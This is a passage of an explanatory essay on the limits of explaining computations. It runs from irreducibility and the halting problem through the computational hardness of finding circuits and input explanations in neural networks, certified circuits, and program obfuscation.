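This seems right about natural processes. Antihydra is an even clearer example, because for any practical purpose we can predict that it will run forever, though nobody can prove it. But Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument is weaker for computers. He says that no real prediction is perfectly accurate, yet people routinely predict every digit of one laptop's output by running the same program on another. They also need this precision for things like bank balances. If a program's output is irreducible, a rough estimate may not be an adequate substitute for running it.

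### Predicting a coarser pattern

Approximations of this kind can be exact about what they describe. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that in 2006 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld turned cellular automata that seem irreducible into predictable ones by coarse-graining them. They combined neighbouring cells into larger cells and looked for a new rule that the larger cells follow. Running the old rule and then combining the cells has to give the same result as combining the cells and then running the new rule. Causal abstraction imposes a similar condition on an algorithm and the system it describes.

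In the cellular automaton Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. From a random start, this produces an irregular pattern. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block "full" if it reads 111. Three 1s in a row arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, which arise only from seven, which arise only from nine. So after three steps, a block is full exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. This is Rule 128 applied to blocks, and under it full regions shrink from both ends. We can therefore predict whether a block will be full after 3,000 steps without running them, by checking whether it and the 3,000 cells on either side are all 1 at the start. But this doesn't tell us which cells will be 1 in the blocks that aren't full.

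A coarse description can leave out almost everything about a system. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions that Rule 110 can be coarse-grained into Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. One way to do this is to divide the row into blocks of five cells and label a block 1 only if it reads 01010. No row can lead to 01010 under Rule 110, so every label is 0 after the first step. This prediction is exact and holds forever, but we learn from it only that an impossible pattern never appears. So even when an irreducible system has a predictable coarse description, we still need to know whether that description includes what we care about.

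### What applies to a finite network

Most of these results don't apply directly to a network that computes its output in a fixed number of steps. The mammogram classifier always finishes after eighteen layers, so we already know that it stops. Rice's theorem doesn't apply either, because there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. In principle, we could answer any question about the classifier's outputs by running it on every possible image. That would take too much computation in practice, which raises the separate question of whether a faster method exists.

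The halting problem is also solvable for any computer with a fixed amount of memory, as Curtis-Trudel explains. Such a computer has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so we can find out whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats. This may take too long in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

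The busy beaver results concern machines with only a few states but unlimited tape and time. P-completeness concerns how the computation needed grows with the number of steps, so it sets no minimum for a network of one fixed size. These results come closest to applying to a language model writing a long text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input and the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. If the model works without randomness and can read only a limited amount of text at once, it must eventually stop or repeat itself. If it can also store and retrieve unlimited notes, it may be able to simulate a Turing machine, in which case the halting problem applies.

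Whether a network is irreducible hardly matters for a single input, because running it takes little compute. But researchers usually want to know something about many inputs, such as whether any of them leads to a dangerous output, and running the network on one input doesn't show that.

### Explaining without predicting

Bedau's account treats explanation and prediction together, but we can have one without the other. Balmer's formula predicts the colours of hydrogen without explaining them, and the 215-state machine is an example of the reverse. We know that its algorithm searches for a contradiction in set theory, which explains everything it does at each stage of the search. If it ever stopped, we would know why, but we can't prove from the axioms of set theory that it never will.

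In pinball, similarly, we can explain why the ball fell to the left by saying that it hit the left side of a particular pin, even if nobody could have predicted this. Cook explained how Rule 110 computes, but he did not find a way to predict its behaviour faster than by running it. His proof describes patterns that travel along the row at fixed speeds, and shows how their collisions can carry out the steps of a computation.

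Irreducibility limits some explanations. The only explanation for why a particular cell of Rule 110 is 1 after a million steps may be the whole history that led to it, which has the same faults as the trace of a neural network. An algorithm can explain what kind of thing a system does even when a particular outcome has no short explanation.

### Impossibility theorems as explanations

Curtis-Trudel argues that the halting theorem explains why laptops, people with pencils and every other kind of computer fail to solve the halting problem. He compares it to the puzzle of crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. Nobody ever managed this because the layout of the bridges makes such a walk mathematically impossible. Likewise, different laws of physics might change how a laptop works, but no laptop that computes as a Turing machine does could solve the halting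 problem.

If this is right, there is a kind of explanation that neither side of the dispute over mechanisms had in mind. It explains a failure by showing that no algorithm could succeed, without describing the laptop's parts or any algorithm it runs. Curtis-Trudel also thinks this explanation isn't causal, although many philosophers assume that all computational explanations are.

A real laptop has limited memory, and the halting problem is solvable for machines with limited memory, so it isn't clear that Turing's theorem applies to laptops. Curtis-Trudel replies that the amount of memory is incidental. Adding more would leave the laptop's basic operations unchanged, so ignoring the limit shows what those operations can and can't achieve. Although laptops are built quite differently from Turing machines, the theorem carries over to them because each can simulate the other if memory is unlimited.

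This reply works better for some questions than for others. Turing's theorem fully explains why programmers have never written a tester that can tell whether every program will stop, however much memory they had. Its proof also shows how to write, for any tester they might propose, a program that the tester gets wrong. But the theorem doesn't explain why a laptop can't tell whether one particular program, limited to 300 bits of memory, will ever stop. A method for that program exists, but checking every state would take too long and nobody has found a shortcut.

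## Explanations that exist but are too hard to find

The search for an explanation can also take too long. Suppose a few of a network's 100 components are enough to produce some behaviour, but we don't know which. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Unlike the halting problem, this problem has a method that always works, but there may be no method that is much faster.

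### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

We can quickly check whether a proposed circuit works on a given input by running it. Problems like this belong to the class NP, which means a computer can check a proposed solution in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, the same limit used for solving problems in P. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it.

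Some of these problems become manageable when one quantity is small. If we know our circuit has ten components, only about 17 trillion candidates remain, and the computer can test them in five hours. But for a network of 1,000 components, testing every ten-component circuit would take 8 million years. A better method would have a running time that may grow very quickly with the small quantity, called the parameter, but grows only as a fixed power of the input size. A problem that can be solved this way is called fixed-parameter tractable.

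In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with two NP-complete problems. The first amounts to placing at most k guards at street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or both. We can take any unguarded street, try a guard at each end in turn, and repeat. This gives at most 2ᵏ combinations, so ten guards in a town of 1,000 streets take about a million steps. The second amounts to finding k people who all know one another. Theorists believe that no method for this problem confines the explosive growth to k.

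### Searching for circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) turns researchers' goals into exact questions about networks made of layers of simple units. For example, a sufficient circuit is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when we remove all the other units. Depending on the question, it must do this for one input or for every possible input.

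| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k units? | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one unit it can't lose? | Fast | Unknown |

The first question is harder when the circuit must match the network on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit is hard. We would have to show that no input makes the two differ. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data often fail elsewhere. They also found a method for identifying units that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another, which is fast because it can test each unit separately.

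To prove that finding small sufficient circuits is hard, Adolfi and colleagues showed that a fast method for it would also find groups of mutual acquaintances. A simplified version of the argument starts with a party where we want to find four people who all know one another. We build a network with these units:

- an input unit that is always 1
- a unit for each guest, which copies the input
- a unit for each pair of guests who know each other, which adds the pair's two values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is on only if both guests' units are on
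- an output unit that gives "yes" if at least six pair units are on.

Four people form six pairs, so if fewer than six pairs of guests know each other, no four guests all know one another. Otherwise the whole network outputs "yes", and we look for a circuit of at most 12 units that does the same. It needs the input unit, the output unit and at least six pair units, which leaves room for at most four guest units. Four guests can supply six pairs only if they all know one another, so the circuit exists exactly when there is such a group.

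This network has four layers, one input, one output and small weights however many guests come, and we are looking for only 12 units. Keeping all these quantities small therefore doesn't make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. But the network gets wider with each guest. If its depth and width are both small, it has few units in total, and we can try every circuit.

Even approximate answers can be hard to find, though a circuit of 15 units could be nearly as useful as one of 12. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest sufficient circuit, or get as close to it as we like in percentage terms. They also ruled out fast methods that fail in only a few cases, and methods that use random choices to be usually right or usually fast.

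A weaker kind of circuit is much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and we know at least one unit whose removal would break it. To find one, we list the units and imagine removing them in order. The circuit works when we have removed none and fails when we have removed all of them, so at some point one more removal breaks it. We can find such a point by binary search, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, which takes about seven tests for 100 units. The resulting circuit may still contain dozens of units that contribute nothing.

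Many researchers search for explanations by removing one component at a time and leaving it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example where this fails. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its three units are 1. One unit holds B and the other two both hold A. The two A units cancel out, so the output is always B. Removing either A unit alone changes the output, so the search stops at three units, although the B unit would be enough.

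### Explaining decisions by their inputs

Researchers had already asked similar questions about inputs. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features. These two features are a sufficient reason for the decision. The problem is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is easy for a linear model, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. We rank the features by how much they contributed to the decision and take as many from the top as we need. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, although people usually consider trees easy to understand. It is harder still for neural networks. However, counting the ways of filling in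 unknown features that lead to acceptance is easy for trees and hard for linear models. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that these results measure how well people understand a model.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, considered the problem of finding the smallest set of features that determines every decision a model makes. "Hard" in this table means NP-complete or coNP-complete. A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

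| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Fast |
| Neural network | Harder still | Hard |

One decision can have many smallest reasons. If three people vote "yes" and the majority wins, any two of the votes are enough to determine the result. But there is only one smallest set of features that determines every decision, because it consists of every feature that ever makes a difference. In this example, it contains all three votes. We can find this set by discarding unnecessary features in any order, though for a neural network, checking that a feature is unnecessary is hard.

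Deciding whether a feature can ever change a decision is hard for linear models too. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers and one feature has a weight of 1. That feature can change a decision only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly one less than the threshold. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete.

The smallest set for all decisions may include nearly every feature and so explain little. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore studied reasons that only have to make a decision likely. Suppose a bank approves a loan unless the applicant has debts and no job, and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with debts and a job gets a loan. Her chance of approval is 75% if we know nothing about her, but falls to 50% if we learn only that she has debts. Adding a true fact made the explanation worse,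 so a search that adds or removes one feature at a time can go wrong.

Bassan and colleagues proved that adding a feature can't make an explanation worse when we average over all inputs. For example, two randomly chosen applicants get the same decision 62.5% of the time, and this rises to 75% if they have the same answer to the question about debts. For a fixed set of data and any model that runs quickly, a fast method can therefore find a set of features that reaches a chosen level of agreement but falls below it if we remove any of them. Finding such a set for a single decision by a neural network is still NP-hard.

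A fixed set of test data may not represent all the inputs a system can receive. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a classifier of handwritten digits that reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 test inputs, but fifteen are necessary for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier has the structure of a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions with one answer each, so Simas could establish this by comparing the regions. For programs in general, checking that even one input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Finding an explanation may therefore take far more computation for someone who has to discover a system's structure than for someone who already knows it.

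### Whether trained networks are hard cases

Unless P = NP, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but many cases may still be easy. Programs called SAT solvers often solve large NP-complete problems in logic. Since the one-input version of the sufficient-circuit problem is NP-complete, researchers could translate it into a form that these solvers accept. Trained networks may also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find than those in networks constructed to encode other hard problems.

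Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often produce conflicting circuits or circuits that don't match the network. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Conflicting circuits may also all be correct, as they were in the small networks that compute XOR. Nanda and colleagues found the circles in their modular-addition network without testing every set of units, though that network performed only one simple task.

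The theorems also concern finding the smallest circuit, which is a narrower goal than explanation. A researcher may not need the smallest circuit, and would still have to work out what its units do after finding it. How hard a circuit is to find doesn't determine how hard its procedure is to understand.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also give up some speed for certainty. Hadad and colleagues used verifiers, which are programs that prove statements about a network's outputs over a range of inputs. They joined a network and a proposed circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier had to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, even if the input changes slightly.

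They tried this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and pictures from a taxiing aircraft. On average the circuits had between 7 and 30 components, which were single units for the digits and filters for the other images. For the digits, an ordinary search took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 units, but only 19% of these stayed close to the network over the whole range. The search with proofs took about ten minutes and found circuits of about 16 units, all of which stayed close. For everyday objects, the search with proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit.

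Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the components left out. Researchers usually set these components to zero or to their average value, a somewhat arbitrary choice. A certified circuit gives nearly the same output whatever values they take, within the range that nearby inputs can produce. Under some further conditions, a circuit with both guarantees keeps working when we add components to it. The search then can't get stuck as it did with the two A units, and it ends with a circuit from which we can't remove any group of components without breaking it.

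In some runs, researchers could prove that the circuit they had found was the smallest possible, because its size matched a lower bound. For example, if every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, then it needs at least two components, since no component belongs to all three groups. But current verifiers can't handle the largest models, and the guarantees cover only inputs close to the chosen images.

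*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers larger networks, including GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. It does this by certifying a different property, that a component stays in the circuit when a few of the examples used to find the circuit change. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few can change the circuit. Anani and colleagues repeat the search on many random selections of the examples and keep only the components that turn up consistently. Suppose each selection leaves out each example with a probability of 90%, and a component has more than a 95% chance of being in the resulting circuit. By their formula, adding, removing or replacing any five examples can't change the decision to include that component.

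Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components. The certified circuit for crocodiles kept units that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. But the certificate guarantees only that the circuit is stable. A search method that always chose the same wrong units would pass, so the evidence that these circuits are faithful comes from the accuracy tests.

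### Programs that hide their method

Cryptographers have studied how well someone could hide a program's method on purpose, although nobody designs a trained network to be hard to understand. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its text is hard to understand. Ideally, we would learn nothing from the new text that we couldn't learn by running the program.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its text reveals no more than running it does. Roughly, their counterexample is a program that contains a secret password and a secret reply. If we enter the password, it outputs the reply. If we enter the text of another program, it runs that program on the password and outputs "yes" if the result is the secret reply. Anyone who has the text of this program, however scrambled, can enter it into the program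 itself and get "yes", but someone who can only run the program has practically no chance of writing a text that passes the test.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, no efficient method can tell which one an obfuscated program came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct such an obfuscator, assuming that several well-studied cryptographic problems are hard.

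Suppose someone writes a program that computes 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding 2, makes it the same length as one that adds 1 and then doubles, and obfuscates it. We can read every line of the result, run it on any number and intervene on any step. We may well guess that it computes 2x + 2. But if the obfuscation is secure, we can't feasibly tell which procedure the programmer started with, although the programmer could tell us in a sentence. If the programmer also gave us the obfuscator's random choices, we could confirm the answer by repeating the obfuscation.

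The author's procedure can still explain how the obfuscated program works, not just where it came from, but this depends on how the program was obfuscated. In a construction proposed in 2013, the program calculates with encrypted values. When the input is 3, the intermediate result 6 still appears, but only someone with the key can read it. The explanation that the program doubles first is then true of the running program, and it is short, but we would have to break the encryption to find it.

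Someone can therefore have every instruction a system follows and still be unable to find an explanation of it. The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, would guarantee only that a checkable reason exists, not that anyone can find it. The obfuscation results don't show that trained networks are unreadable, because training isn't designed to hide a key and obfuscated programs are enormously slower than the originals. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can recover the original procedure from every program. A method that works on trained networks must therefore rely on some structure that obfuscated programs lack.
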